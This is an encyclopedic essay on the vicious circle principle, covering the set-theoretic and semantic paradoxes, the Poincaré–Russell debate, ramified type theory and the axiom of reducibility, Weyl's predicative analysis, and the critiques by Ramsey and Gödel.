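# The vicious circle principle: Russell and Poincaré against impredicative definitions

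## The paradoxes and the rule drawn from them

The vicious circle principle is the rule, in logic and the philosophy of mathematics, that no totality may contain members definable only in terms of that totality. A totality here is a collection definite enough for statements about "all" its members to make sense. The French mathematician Henri Poincaré and the British philosopher Bertrand Russell drew the rule in 1906 from a group of paradoxes in logic and set theory. Russell built a system of logic on it in 1908, and Whitehead and Russell (1910) used a version of that system in *Principia Mathematica* to try to derive mathematics from logic. The same debate produced the distinction between predicative and impredicative definitions, which Cantini and Bruni (2021) count among the lasting by-products of the paradoxes.

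Russell and Poincaré approached the paradoxes with opposing views of what mathematics rests on. In *The Principles of Mathematics* (1903), Russell set out to show that all of pure mathematics follows from a few logical principles. Lepage (2009) recounts in *Definitions and Contradictions* that Russell ran into the first paradox described below when the book was almost finished, and gave it a five-page chapter. Poincaré thought Russell's project was mistaken. He held that mathematical induction (the step from "true of 0, and true of n + 1 whenever true of n" to "true of every natural number") rests on an intuition that logic cannot supply. He had long called logic sterile, and after the paradoxes appeared he remarked that it was no longer sterile, since it had produced contradictions.

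### Two paradoxes

Russell's paradox needs one assumption, that any condition determines the class of things that meet it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Russell's Paradox* gives the example of "x is prime", which determines the class of prime numbers. Even a contradictory condition determines a class, the empty class.

Most classes are not members of themselves: the class of prime numbers is not a prime number. Some classes do seem to be members of themselves. The class of all classes with more than one member, for instance, has more than one member. Now take "is not a member of itself" as the condition, and let R be the class of all classes that meet it. Then, whatever class x may be:

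x is a member of R if and only if x is not a member of x.

R is a class too, so x may stand for R, and the formula becomes:

R is a member of R if and only if R is not a member of R.

If R is a member of itself, it fails the condition for membership, so it is not a member. If R is not a member of itself, it meets the condition, so it is a member.

Richard's paradox concerns numbers and the words that define them. The French mathematician Jules Richard first stated it in a letter to Louis Olivier, director of the *Revue générale des sciences*, according to MacTutor's *Richard Jules*. The letter, *The principles of mathematics and the problem of sets* (Richard, 1905), starts with a table that lists every string of two letters in alphabetical order, then every string of three, then of four, and so on. Anything that can be written in finitely many words appears somewhere in the table. Richard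 then strikes out every string that does not define a number. The remaining strings define a first number, a second, a third and so on, and he calls the set of these numbers E.

He then defines a number N that begins with 0 and a decimal point. Its nth decimal digit is 1 if the nth decimal digit of the nth number in E is 8 or 9, and otherwise is one more than that digit. If the first three numbers in E were 0.333…, 3.141… and 0.500…, N would begin 0.451. N differs from the nth number in E in the nth decimal place, so it is not in E. (None of N's decimal digits is 0 or 9, so N can't be a number in E written another way, as 0.4999… is another way of writing 0.5.) Yet the definition of N is a finite string of words. It appears in the table and defines a number, so N ought to be in E.

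Berry's paradox has the same structure but is much shorter. Whitehead and Russell, who thank G. G. Berry of the Bodleian Library in their preface, state it in terms of syllables. Only finitely many names have fewer than nineteen syllables, and there are infinitely many integers, so some integers have no name that short. The least of these, according to Whitehead and Russell, is 111,777. But "the least integer not nameable in fewer than nineteen syllables" is an eighteen-syllable name for that integer.

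The circularity is easy to miss, because the definition of R does not mention R and Berry's phrase does not mention itself. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Predicative and Impredicative Definitions* explains that Poincaré and Russell found it in the range each definition generalizes over, which would include the thing defined. In Russell's case the range is all classes, and R would be one of them. The contradiction appears when R replaces x. If x could not stand for R, the first formula could be kept and the second would not follow from it.

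In Richard's paradox, the definition of N refers to the whole of E, and N would be a member of E. The string for N is struck out unless it defines a number. It defines a number only if E is already fixed, and E is not fixed until the striking-out is complete. Berry's phrase uses the word "nameable", which covers all names, including the phrase itself. Whitehead and Russell found the same pattern in all seven paradoxes they listed, including the liar ("I am lying"). Each starts from a claim about all cases of some kind, and the claim yields a new case that both is and is not of that kind.

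### The exchange of 1906

Richard thought his contradiction was only apparent. The string that defines N mentions E, but E is not yet defined at that string's place in the table. He argued that the string therefore has no meaning there and should be removed, along with the other strings that define nothing.

Poincaré adopted most of this in "Les mathématiques et la logique", an article in the *Revue de métaphysique et de morale* for May 1906, and credited Richard. His one change was to propose that E contain only the numbers definable in finitely many words without using the notion of E. The string for N then has a meaning and defines a number, but only with the help of E, so N falls outside E. Poincaré added that the same explanation resolves the other paradoxes, and left readers to check this. However, Simmons (1994), in *A paradox of definability*, draws on an objection by Giuseppe Peano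 to argue that neither Richard's stated solution nor Poincaré's works.

From the start, Poincaré applied the rule to ordinary arithmetic as well as to the paradoxes. Whitehead had offered a proof of the principle of induction that begins by defining a number as "inductive" if it belongs to every class that contains 0 and contains n + 1 whenever it contains n. Poincaré objected that some of those classes might be definable only by using the notion of an inductive number. He therefore called the proof fallacious, and held that such reasoning is illegitimate even when its conclusion is true.

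Poincaré blamed the paradoxes on belief in a completed infinity. "All" has a clear meaning for finitely many objects because they can exist before the definition, but he thought that new objects can always appear when there are infinitely many.

Russell (1906) replied in the same journal in September with *Les paradoxes de la logique*. He had finished the article in English by mid-June, and the French logician Louis Couturat translated it. Russell agreed that a vicious circle lies behind all the paradoxes but disputed what followed from this. Lepage quotes his two main complaints.

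Russell's first complaint was that Poincaré's repair repeats the fault. It defines E as the numbers definable without mentioning E, and so mentions E in its own definition. Russell wrote that to an outsider this "looks more circular than ever". His second, deeper complaint was that the vicious circle principle does not solve the paradoxes and is "merely the result which a theory must yield" if it is to solve them. He thought logic needed an account of expressions with bound variables (variables governed by "all" or "some", which he called apparent variables), and that the principle should follow from that account.

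The first complaint is fair against Poincaré's treatment of E, and Lepage counts it a serious point for Russell, but it does not refute everything in Poincaré's article. Near the end, Poincaré said more generally that a definition of N that depends on all the objects of some kind may be circular if some of those objects cannot be defined without N. This version contains no self-defeating clause about "mentioning", and it is close to what Russell printed two years later. Whitehead and Russell acknowledged their debt to Poincaré in their chapter *The Theory of Logical Types*, with a footnote citing page 307 of his article.

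Russell's second complaint looks even stronger in light of the theory he defended in September 1906, which Landini reconstructs in *New evidence concerning Russell's substitutional theory of classes*. Russell then held that a variable in logic must range over absolutely everything. If nothing that involves a bound variable may lie in that variable's own range, it follows that nothing that involves a bound variable can be an entity. Russell accepted this. On his view, "Everything is identical with itself" asserted the many propositions "this is identical with this", "that is identical with that" and so on, without singling any out, rather than expressing one general proposition.

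By 1908 Russell had readmitted general propositions as entities. He restricted the variables instead, by sorting propositions into levels that he called orders. By Landini's account, Russell drew two quite different logics from the same principle within two years.

### Russell's wordings

Russell never settled on one formulation of the vicious circle principle. Landini quotes the 1906 version, the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes two from 1908, and Whitehead and Russell repeat those two almost word for word in 1910 and add another.

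| Year | Wording | What it keeps out of a totality |
|---|---|---|
| 1906 | Nothing that involves a bound variable may be "among the possible values of the variable" | Anything that involves an "all" or "some" whose range would include it |
| 1908, 1910 | "Whatever involves all of a collection must not be one of the collection" | Anything that has the whole collection somewhere in its content |
| 1908, 1910 | A collection has no total if, given a total, it would have members "only definable in terms of that total" | Anything with no definition except one that goes through the whole collection |
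| 1910 | A set cannot have a total if, given one, it would contain "members which presuppose this total" | Anything that depends on the whole collection being settled first |

The 1906 wording, a rule about variables and their ranges, is the easiest to apply to a formula. The word "involves" suits propositions well. For example, the proposition that all propositions are true or false is about all propositions, so it plainly involves them. The word is much less clear for numbers or classes, because it is hard to say what a number involves.

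The wording "only definable" makes the principle depend on which definitions are available. The phrase "the least natural number that is not the sum of at most four cubes" picks out 5, since 1, 2, 3 and 4 are sums of at most four ones and 5 needs five. The phrase generalizes over all the natural numbers, including 5. But "4 + 1" defines 5 without mentioning that totality, so 5 is not definable *only* in terms of the totality, and this wording does not rule out 5.

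One thing presupposes another if the other has to be definite first. Whitehead and Russell apply this idea to propositional functions, which are expressions such as "x is human" that yield a proposition once x has a value. They argue that a function is definite only if its values are, so none of its values may presuppose the function.

The wordings also differ in what they rule out. The "Whatever involves all of a collection" version takes the collection as given and excludes any member that would involve all of it. The two versions that speak of a "total" exclude no objects but deny that the objects form a totality, by which Whitehead and Russell mean mainly that no statement about "all" of them makes sense. They present the "only definable" version as the converse of the "involves" version, without arguing that the two are equivalent. The logician Kurt Gödel later distinguished three principles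 among these wordings and found some more plausible than others.

### Impredicative definitions

In modern terminology, which follows the diagnosis of the hidden circle, a definition is impredicative if it generalizes over a totality to which the thing defined belongs, and predicative otherwise. The definition of R is therefore impredicative, and so is the definition of 5 by the phrase about cubes, although it looks harmless. For contrast, the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the usual definition of a prime as a natural number greater than 1 whose only divisors are 1 and itself. This definition is predicative because it generalizes over numbers, and the property it defines is not a number.

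The older literature uses the word differently. Russell introduced "predicative" in a paper he read in December 1905 and published the following March. He called a propositional function predicative if it determines a class, and non-predicative if it does not. Calling a function non-predicative in this sense does not explain why it fails to determine a class. For example, "x is not a member of x" is non-predicative because a contradiction follows from supposing that it has a class. Poincaré borrowed the word two months later and supplied a reason, calling a definition non-predicative when it contains a vicious circle. The two senses do not always coincide. Nobody had derived a contradiction from Whitehead's class of inductive numbers, but Poincaré considered its definition circular and therefore non-predicative.

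In 1909 and 1910 Poincaré changed the meaning of "predicative" again. He now said that every definition is a classification, and that one cannot classify objects that do not yet exist. In this later sense, a classification is predicative if introducing new elements does not change how the existing ones are classified. The division of whole numbers into odd and even is predicative, since no further number can make an odd one even. The idea was already present in his 1906 article, where he warned that the rules of logic hold only for classifications that stay fixed throughout an argument.

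Lepage attributes to Poincaré the view that definitions create their objects, so the stock of objects can keep growing. In 1903, Russell held the opposite view, that we discover numbers and no more create them than Columbus created the people he met in the West Indies. Lepage considers this their main disagreement.

Richard had described an unstable case at the end of his 1905 letter. Suppose we add N to the set E at place k in the list and move the later numbers down by one. The words that defined N now define a different number, because the new number's kth digit must differ from the kth digit of the kth number, which is now N.

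## How ramified type theory applies the rule, and what mathematics loses

### Types and orders

Ramified type theory sorts propositional functions into types by the arguments they can take, and into orders by what their bound variables range over. The types start from individuals, which *The Theory of Logical Types* defines as things that are neither propositions nor functions. Functions of individuals, such as "x is human", come next, followed by functions of those functions, such as "φ is true of Napoleon", and so on without end.

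No function can be its own argument. If "x is human" could be, one of its values would be "'x is human' is human". This value involves the function, so the function would have to be definite first, but a function is definite only if its values already are. Whitehead and Russell conclude that there is no such value, so the sentence is meaningless rather than false, and its denial is meaningless too. They also argue, without using the vicious circle principle, that "x is human" is incomplete until x has a value, so substituting it for "Socrates" in "Socrates is human" leaves nothing definite that could be human or fail to be.

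This blocks Russell's paradox because, in their system, every statement about a class is shorthand for a statement about a function that determines the class. "This class is a member of itself" becomes a statement in which a function has itself, or something defined from it, as its argument. That statement is meaningless, and so is "This class is not a member of itself", which leaves no condition to determine R.

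Types do not remove every vicious circle. *The Theory of Logical Types* gives the example "Napoleon had all the qualities of a great general". Replacing Napoleon with x gives the function "for every φ, if φ is a quality required in a great general, then φ is true of x". This function takes an individual as its argument, just as "x is brave" does. But φ ranges over functions of individuals, and if it ranged over all of them, its values would include the function it is used to define.

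Ramified type theory avoids the circle by letting φ range only over first-order functions, whose variables range only over individuals. The Napoleon function then has order 2, so it lies outside the range of φ. In general, a function that generalizes over functions of order n has order at least n + 1. Every order is finite because a function contains only finitely many variables.

| Function | Argument | Range of its bound variables | Order |
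|---|---|---|---|
| x is brave | an individual | no bound variables | 1 |
| x has a brother | an individual | individuals | 1 |
| x has all the first-order qualities of a great general | an individual | first-order functions | 2 |
| x has some second-order quality that Napoleon lacked | an individual | second-order functions | 3 |
| φ is true of Napoleon | a first-order function | no bound variables | 2 |

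Names also divide into orders, which resolves Berry's paradox. A first-order name describes its object by means of a first-order function. A second-order name uses a second-order function and may refer to all first-order names. "Nameable" is meaningless without a specified order. Let k be the least integer that has no first-order name of fewer than nineteen syllables. Berry's phrase, amended to mention first-order names, names k, but it is a second-order name because it generalizes over first-order names. So k still has no first-order name of fewer than nineteen syllables. The amendment also makes the phrase longer, but the solution does not depend on that. Richard's number N is likewise not in E, because its definition has a higher order than the definitions of E's members. Whitehead and Russell treat the liar paradox similarly, by dividing truth into orders.

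### Induction and least upper bounds

The division into orders also breaks up definitions that mathematicians rely on. Call a property inherited if it belongs to n + 1 whenever it belongs to n. Russell's definition of a natural number, which is essentially the one Poincaré attacked in 1906, is then:

x is a natural number if and only if x has every inherited property of 0.

A definition that refers to "every property" must now specify the order of those properties. If we treat the numbers as individuals and count orders from them, a "number of order 1" is something that has every inherited first-order property of 0. A "number of order 2" has every inherited second-order property of 0, and so on. These are only partial versions of the notion of natural number, as Crosilla points out in *Predicativity and Feferman*, and no general definition covers them all. Induction on numbers of order 1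 works only for first-order properties. Being a number of order 1 is not a first-order property, because its definition generalizes over all first-order properties.

It is easy to exaggerate the damage. Citing Russell's 1908 paper, Crosilla gives the example that ramified type theory cannot prove in full generality that the sum of two finite numbers is finite. The obvious proof does fail. It takes a number m of order 1 and uses induction on "m + y is a number of order 1", which is a property of order 2. But at any one order, a small change saves the proof. Choose one inherited first-order property F that 0 has, hold it fixed, and use induction on F(m + y):

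- F(m + 0) is true, because m is a number of order 1 and so has F.
- If F(m + y) is true, then F(m + y + 1) is true, because F is inherited.

With F fixed, F(m + y) does not generalize over properties, so it has order 1 and is true of every number y of order 1. Since F was an arbitrary inherited first-order property of 0, m + y has every such property and is therefore a number of order 1.

If x is a number of order 1, then so is 2ˣ, but this is harder to prove. A simple induction uses the fact that if 2ˣ is a number of order 1, then so is 2ˣ⁺¹, which is 2ˣ + 2ˣ. But "2ˣ is a number of order 1" is a property of order 2, so this proof works only if x is a number of order 2. Using F(2ˣ) instead does not help, because F(2ˣ) need not imply F(2ˣ + 2ˣ). A stronger first-order property does work: "for every a, if F(a) then F(a + 2ˣ)". It is true for x = 0 because F is inherited, and it passes from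 x to x + 1 because adding 2ˣ twice adds 2ˣ⁺¹. It therefore holds for every number x of order 1, and setting a = 0 gives F(2ˣ).

This device works for any fixed number of exponents, but each extra exponent requires a longer property. It does not work for a tower of 2s whose height is x, because the direct proof must assume that x is a number of order 2 to show that the tower is a number of order 1. So addition and powers are still available, but induction is no longer a general principle. Anyone who uses induction has to keep track of the order of the property and show that the numbers involved have an order at least as high.

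Least upper bounds raise a similar problem in analysis, the theory behind calculus. One standard construction identifies a real number with the set of all rational numbers below it. Let S be a set of reals with an upper bound. Its least upper bound is the set of rationals q that meet this condition:

q belongs to some real r in S.

The condition that defines the least upper bound of a set S of reals generalizes over reals. If conditions of order n determine the reals in S, this condition has order n + 1, and so does the least upper bound. For example, √2 is the least upper bound of the reals whose square is at most 2. It ought to be one of those reals, but when defined this way it is one order too high. This case can be repaired, because "q is negative or q² is less than 2" picks out the same rationals without mentioning reals. A theorem about all bounded sets can't assume that such a substitute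 always exists, and in a proof that takes one least upper bound after another, the order rises by one each time. Gödel later treated losses of this kind as evidence against the principle rather than against classical mathematics.

### The axiom of reducibility

Whitehead and Russell recovered the lost proofs by adding the axiom of reducibility. They call a function predicative if it has the lowest order possible for its argument, which differs from the modern sense of the word. Under the axiom, every function is true of exactly the same arguments as some predicative function, though the two may have quite different meanings.

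They illustrate the axiom with the great generals, of whom there have been only finitely many, each born at an instant that (they assume) no one else shares. "x was born at this instant, or at that one, or …", with one clause for each general, is a first-order function true of the great generals and nobody else. Wahl (2011) observes in *The Axiom of Reducibility* that joining functions with "and" or "or" justifies the axiom whenever there are only finitely many functions to join. With infinitely many, the sentence would never end, and the axiom becomes a substantial assumption.

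The axiom of reducibility restores induction because it gives every second-order property of numbers a first-order equivalent. For example, some first-order property is true of exactly those x for which a tower of height x is a number of order 1. Induction on that property shows that the tower is a number of order 1 for every number x of order 1. The axiom also makes least upper bounds reals of the lowest order, because some condition of that order picks out the same rationals as the original higher-order definition.

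The definition of identity also depends on the axiom of reducibility. Whitehead and Russell want to define x and y as identical if whatever is true of x is true of y, but ramified type theory requires them to specify the order of the properties that "whatever" covers. The axiom guarantees that two things with the same first-order properties share all their properties, whereas without it they might still differ in a second-order one.

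The axiom does not by itself revive Berry's paradox. The amended phrase describes k and nothing else, so by the axiom some first-order function is also true of k alone. The contradiction would return if that function supplied a first-order name of fewer than nineteen syllables, but the axiom guarantees only that the function exists, not that anyone can express it briefly, or at all. The Polish logician Leon Chwistek at first thought the axiom led to a contradiction. The British philosopher Frank Ramsey replied in 1925 that the supposed contradiction proves only that some predicative functions are indefinable. Alonzo Church confirmed this in 1976 by working out the limits on what Whitehead and Russell's system can define.

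The drawback of this defence is that it requires functions that no one can express. Wahl argues that the axiom is implausible if functions are constructions of the mind, and more plausible on some other views of functions. Whitehead and Russell accepted it because it leads to results that are nearly beyond doubt and, as far as they could see, to nothing false. They hardly claimed that it was self-evident, and they even admitted that their use of the vicious circle principle might be "more drastic than it need be". The German mathematician Hermann Weyl wrote that with the axiom Russell "causes reason to commit harikari", and Ramsey objected that it is not a truth of logic.

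Russell tried to justify induction without the axiom of reducibility in a 1925 appendix to the second edition of *Principia Mathematica*. In 1944 Gödel pointed out an elementary logical mistake in line 3 of the proof of lemma ∗89.16 and called another step highly questionable. This left open whether the argument could be repaired, but according to the logician Alasdair Urquhart, John Myhill supplied strong evidence in 1974 that it cannot. Myhill used models, structures in which the rules of a theory are all true, to prove that ramified type theory without reducibility contains no proof of the kind Russell attempted. Without the axiom, then, the system of *Principia* does not yield full induction.

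### Weyl's analysis

Weyl took another approach in *Das Kontinuum* (1918), which uses neither orders nor the axiom of reducibility. Like Poincaré, Weyl took the natural numbers and induction as given, instead of defining the numbers by logic. He called the idea of iteration, of repeating a step again and again, "an ultimate foundation of mathematical thought".

Adams and Luo (2008), in *Weyl's Predicative Classical Mathematics as a Logic-Enriched Type Theory*, reconstruct Weyl's system and check many of the proofs in his book by computer. In their version, a condition determines a set only if its bound variables range over basic objects such as natural numbers, and never over sets or functions. But induction applies to every proposition in the system, so the difficulty about orders of number doesn't arise.

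The restriction on sets requires some ingenuity. The usual definition of "X has exactly n members" is that some function pairs off the members of X with the first n numbers, but this generalizes over functions. Weyl instead uses repetition. Every set has at least 0 members, and X has at least n + 1 members if removing one of its members leaves a set with at least n.

Weyl gave up the theorem that every bounded set of reals has a least upper bound, and relied on sequences instead. If r₁, r₂, r₃, … is an increasing sequence of reals with an upper bound, its limit is the set of rationals that belong to rₙ for some natural number n. This condition quantifies over natural numbers, not reals, so it determines a set in Weyl's system.

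Crosilla reports that this was enough for Weyl to develop large parts of nineteenth-century analysis. Adams and Luo add that when a standard result can't be obtained, a weaker one often works just as well in practice. The American logician Solomon Feferman later formulated a system inspired by Weyl's that is only as strong as Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for the natural numbers. He found that it covers most of classical analysis and a good deal of modern analysis, and conjectured that predicative methods suffice for all the analysis that science uses. Working mathematicians therefore lose much less under the principle than the failure of Russell's definition of number would suggest.

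### How far predicative mathematics can go

Weyl stopped at sets whose definitions generalize over natural numbers. It seems natural to go further by generalizing over these sets to define new ones, then repeating the process with the new sets included. This brings back orders, which can continue past every finite stage. Ordinals number the stages, with ω coming after 0, 1, 2, …, then ω + 1, and so on. Each ordinal measures the length of a well-ordering, an ordering in which every non-empty part has a first member.

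The notion of a well-ordering is itself impredicative, so a predicativist cannot simply assume all the ordinals. In 1958 the logician Georg Kreisel therefore proposed that one may go on to a stage only after proving, at an earlier stage, that an ordering of the required length is a well-ordering. In the mid-1960s Feferman and the German logician Kurt Schütte independently showed that this process reaches every ordinal below one known as Γ₀ (gamma-nought), but not Γ₀ itself. Crosilla explains that several of Feferman's other approaches, some of which avoid orders, led to the same limit, and that logicians took this agreement as support for it.

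Avron (2024), in *Poincaré–Weyl's Predicativity*, rejects the limit. Avron's main argument concerns the step from the first stage to the second, which generalizes over the sets of the first stage and so must treat them as a totality. Generalizing over natural numbers is enough to define each of those sets, but not the collection of them all. The only reasonable definition Avron can find for the collection uses the set of all true sentences of arithmetic, which does not belong to the first stage. So the construction already relies on principles that Feferman's and Schütte's systems leave out.

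Avron instead starts from Poincaré's later idea that a predicative definition picks out the same thing however many new objects appear, and uses it to develop a set theory without types in which one can define Γ₀ and much larger ordinals.

The objection about the first stage is serious because it applies the predicativist's own standard to the construction. It does less harm to Feferman's aim, because he located the limit from outside, by impredicative reasoning, and accepted that a convinced predicativist could not recognize Γ₀ as the limit. The larger ordinals are predicative only if stability under new objects is the right test, so someone who uses the vicious circle principle instead can still stop at Γ₀. Eastaugh (2026), in *From foundations to applications*, describes the limit as widely but not universally accepted.

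Eastaugh writes about reverse mathematics, in which logicians determine which axioms a theorem needs by deriving those axioms from the theorem. They can therefore identify which theorems predicative mathematics loses. ACA₀, one of the standard systems in reverse mathematics, restricts sets in roughly the way Weyl did, and Eastaugh counts everything provable in it as predicative. This includes the theorem that every bounded sequence of reals has a convergent subsequence.

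The Cantor–Bendixson theorem, which states that every closed set of reals consists of a countable part and a part with no isolated points, cannot be proved predicatively. It implies an axiom that lets a condition define a set of natural numbers even if the condition generalizes over all such sets, including the one it defines. Kreisel remarked in 1962 that theorems of ordinary analysis either can be proved using only the kind of sets Weyl allowed or are not predicative at all. Theorems that are predicative but require more than Weyl's sets have only recently started to appear, among them versions of a theorem about infinite paths in graphs.

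The theory of computation offers a much stricter use of the idea. By a common standard, a calculation is feasible if the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length. Ladha, Luo and Tian (2026), in *Feasibilism, Explication, and the Cobham-Edmonds Thesis*, interpret this standard as a form of predicativity. They draw on Stephen Bellantoni and Stephen Cook's scheme for functions that work through their input digit by digit. In this scheme, a function may use the results of its earlier steps as data, but not to decide how long a further repetition runs.

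Suppose a function doubles the length of its output at every step. Copying the earlier output digit by digit takes as many repetitions as that output has digits, so the scheme excludes the function. Ladha and colleagues treat a process as circular if its length depends on what it is still producing. The functions that remain are exactly the feasible ones. They call the link that earlier work drew between predicativity and feasibility rather vague, and their own version depends on a broad reading of "predicative". Their standard excludes exponential growth, whereas the numbers of order 1 in ramified type theory include 2ˣ whenever they include x.

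## The objections of Ramsey and Gödel

In 1908 the German mathematician Ernst Zermelo answered Poincaré with an example from ordinary mathematics. The fundamental theorem of algebra states that every polynomial equation of degree 1 or more has a complex solution. A standard proof takes the greatest lower bound of the sizes of the polynomial's values at all complex numbers. It then shows that the polynomial reaches this bound and that the bound must be 0. The bound is therefore one of the sizes that its own definition refers to. Dean and Walsh (2016), in *The Prehistory of the Subsystems of Second-Order Arithmetic*, report Zermelo's conclusion that a ban on such definitions would make "science impossible".

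Poincaré conceded in 1909 and 1910 that the objection had force, but replied that this proof needs only bounds of rational numbers. A polynomial is continuous, so its values at points with rational coordinates determine the bound. Weyl later proved the theorem within the restricted system of *Das Kontinuum*.

Repairing one proof does not show whether the original definition was faulty. If a definition creates its object, as Poincaré believed, it cannot refer to a totality that already contains that object. But the circle looks harmless if the definition only picks out an object that exists independently of it, and Ramsey and Gödel both argued that the definitions mathematicians use do this.

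### Ramsey's account of order

Ramsey agreed with Russell that mathematics is part of logic, and followed the Austrian philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein in holding that logical truths are tautologies, which hold whatever the facts may be. In *The Foundations of Mathematics*, Ramsey (1925) objected that the axiom of reducibility is not a tautology. If true, it is true by a "happy accident", and a theorem that depends on it has not really been proved. But without the axiom, ordinary analysis loses its general theorem about least upper bounds. Ramsey would neither accept the axiom nor give up analysis, so he concluded that something was wrong with the theory of orders.

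Ramsey gave two examples of harmless circles. The first is referring to a man as the tallest in a group, which picks him out by generalizing over a group that includes him. The second is the conjunction of the four propositions p, q, "p or q" and "p and q". This conjunction is true exactly when p and q are both true, so it is the proposition "p and q", which is one of the four.

Ramsey extended this to the properties that mathematics needs by arguing that order belongs to symbols and not to what they express. He identified a proposition with the possibilities it allows and excludes. "Socrates is wise" and "Socrates is wise, and someone is wise" allow the same possibilities, so they express the same proposition. But only the longer sentence contains a bound variable, so the two sentences differ in order. Ramsey compared order to the numerator of a fraction, which differs between 1/2 and 2/4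 even though they are the same number.

Ramsey treated a general statement as a conjunction with one clause for each case, even when there are infinitely many cases. "Everything is φ" amounts to "a is φ, and b is φ, and …". He then let φ range over every function built from finitely or infinitely many simple functions, such as "x is wise", using "and", "or" and "not". He called these functions "predicative", giving the word yet another sense.

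On Ramsey's account, "x has every property that all great generals have" is a long conjunction that contains, for each property φ, the clause "if all great generals have φ, then x has φ". Each clause is a function in Ramsey's range, and so is their conjunction. The conjunction therefore belongs to the totality that its definition generalizes over, just as "p and q" belongs to the set of four. Ramsey no longer needs the axiom of reducibility, because his range includes every function that the axiom was meant to replace.

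The example of the tallest man supports this argument less than it seems to. Picard (1993), in *Impredicativity and Turn of the Century Foundations of Mathematics*, points out that the definition is impredicative but the man is not. We can point to him, call him by name or measure his height, so he is not definable *only* in terms of the group, and Russell's wording never excluded him. The same is true of "p and q", which a truth table can define. The property of having every property of a great general is a better test, since it is hard to see how to define it without generalizing over properties. But Picard doubts that it is obviously a further property beyond the many that great generals share.

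The harder cases therefore depend on Ramsey's infinite conjunctions. Ramsey thought it "logically a mere accident" that we cannot write propositions of infinite length. Gödel (1944), in *Russell's Mathematical Logic*, replied that an infinite conjunction is itself a kind of infinite collection, more complicated than a class, and that it also has a meaning, which only an infinite mind could understand.

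Gödel added that anyone who ignores the difference between finite and infinite has a simpler option. If a class has only the members a, b and c, "x belongs to the class" means "x is a, or x is b, or x is c". Extending this to infinitely many members leads to set theory without going through infinitely long propositions. This is a strong reply to Ramsey's claim to have based mathematics on tautologies, because his tautologies already assume infinite collections, but it does not show that impredicative definitions are circular.

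### The two groups of paradoxes

Russell had introduced orders to block paradoxes such as Berry's and Richard's, so Ramsey had to deal with those paradoxes in another way. He sorted eight paradoxes into two groups.

| Group | Paradoxes | Terms they use |
|---|---|---|
| A | Russell's paradox; its counterpart for relations; Burali-Forti's paradox of the greatest ordinal | Logical and mathematical terms, such as "class" and "number" |
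| B | The liar; Berry's; Richard's; the least indefinable ordinal; Weyl's paradox of "heterological" | Terms for thought, language or symbols, such as "name" and "define" |

Weyl's paradox concerns adjectives. "Short" is a short word, but "long" is not a long word. An adjective is heterological if, like "long", it is not true of itself. Then "heterological" is heterological if and only if it is not.

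Without types, the paradoxes in Group A would arise inside a system of mathematics, and types are enough to prevent them. The paradoxes in Group B cannot arise there, because a system of pure mathematics has no words for naming or meaning. Ramsey concluded that mathematics needs only simple type theory, which keeps types and drops orders.

Gödel agreed that types are independent of the vicious circle principle. A class that has both individuals and classes of individuals as members breaks the rules of type theory, but it need not be circular.

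Ramsey still had to explain the Group B contradictions. In his analysis, a word is heterological if it means some property that it lacks. Without orders, being heterological is itself one of the properties that "some property" covers. The contradiction follows only if "heterological" means that property in the same sense of "means" that the definition uses, and Ramsey denied this. The definition contains a variable that ranges over properties, so "heterological" means its property in a more complicated way than a name or a simple adjective does. We could widen "means" to include this way. But the definition of "heterological" contains "means", so it would also become more complicated, and the word would again fall outside the widened sense.

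Ramsey concluded that "the meanings of meaning form an illegitimate totality". He therefore kept the ban on illegitimate totalities, but applied it to the ways in which words have meaning and no longer to the properties and propositions they express.

Later writers often call the two groups "logical" and "semantic", but Ramsey's Group B is broader than "semantic" suggests. It includes any paradox that refers to thought, so a paradox about what someone knows or believes would belong there even if it did not mention the meaning of words. Ramsey located the fault in what he called epistemology, and Gödel called these paradoxes "epistemological".

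The division also sorts the paradoxes by their vocabulary, which does not prove that the two groups have different causes. Ramsey himself saw that Peano had not done enough by calling Richard's paradox a matter of linguistics, since it combines mathematical and linguistic ideas and a linguist could just as well blame the mathematics. The division is convincing as an account of what a mathematical system has to guard against, and Ramsey needed only that to drop orders from mathematics.

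### Gödel's three principles

Gödel wrote his essay for a volume on Russell's philosophy. Russell had not worked on mathematical logic for about eighteen years and did not answer the essay in detail. According to the introductory note in Gödel's *Collected Works*, however, he thought it "highly probable" that many of the criticisms were justified.

Gödel read Russell's phrases "definable only in terms of", "involving" and "presupposing" as expressing three different principles. He considered the second and third much more plausible than the first. Only the first rules out the impredicative definitions that classical mathematics relies on.

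A least upper bound shows the difference. Its definition generalizes over all real numbers, but the bound itself, on the construction described earlier, is a set of rationals. That set does not involve the totality of reals, nor does it presuppose that totality, if "presuppose" means that the set could not exist without it. At most, we might be unable to identify the set without referring to all the reals.

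The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy restates the "definable" principle without the word "only". That stricter version would ban even the harmless definition of 5 by sums of cubes.

### The case against the "definable" principle

Gödel observed that classical mathematics violates the "definable" form of the vicious circle principle, because its axioms imply the existence of real numbers that its language can define only by referring to all real numbers. *Principia* also violates the principle once it includes the axiom of reducibility. Gödel regarded this as evidence that the principle is false rather than that classical mathematics is false.

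Whitehead and Russell had defended the axiom of reducibility in the same way, judging a logical assumption by its consequences. The argument is reasonable, but it does not explain why impredicative definitions are legitimate. It is also weaker now than in 1944, because Feferman's work suggests that predicative methods can supply the analysis that science uses. Someone who accepts the vicious circle principle can therefore keep the mathematics that has the best support from outside mathematics and doubt only the rest.

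Gödel next argued that "all" may not work like a long conjunction, so that a statement about all the members of a totality need not refer to each of them. If it does refer to each, an impredicative definition looks circular, because one of those members is the thing we are defining. Rudolf Carnap and C. H. Langford had suggested that a general statement asserts that something is necessary or provable. We can prove that every number has some property without considering the numbers one by one. Gödel admitted that this view has difficulties, but thought that it would remove the circle.

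He also admitted that the suggestion would not help someone who believes that we construct properties, because that person would have to divide "can be proved" into orders as well and would lose the impredicative definitions again. The argument about "all" is therefore of little use against the people most inclined to accept the vicious circle principle.

Gödel's main argument is that the principle holds only for things we construct, because we cannot construct a thing from a totality that already includes it. If a thing exists independently of us, he saw "nothing in the least absurd" in its being describable only by reference to such a totality. He thought that classes and concepts (his word for properties and relations) exist independently of our definitions, and that we need them for a satisfactory theory of mathematics just as we need physical bodies for a satisfactory theory of what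 we perceive.

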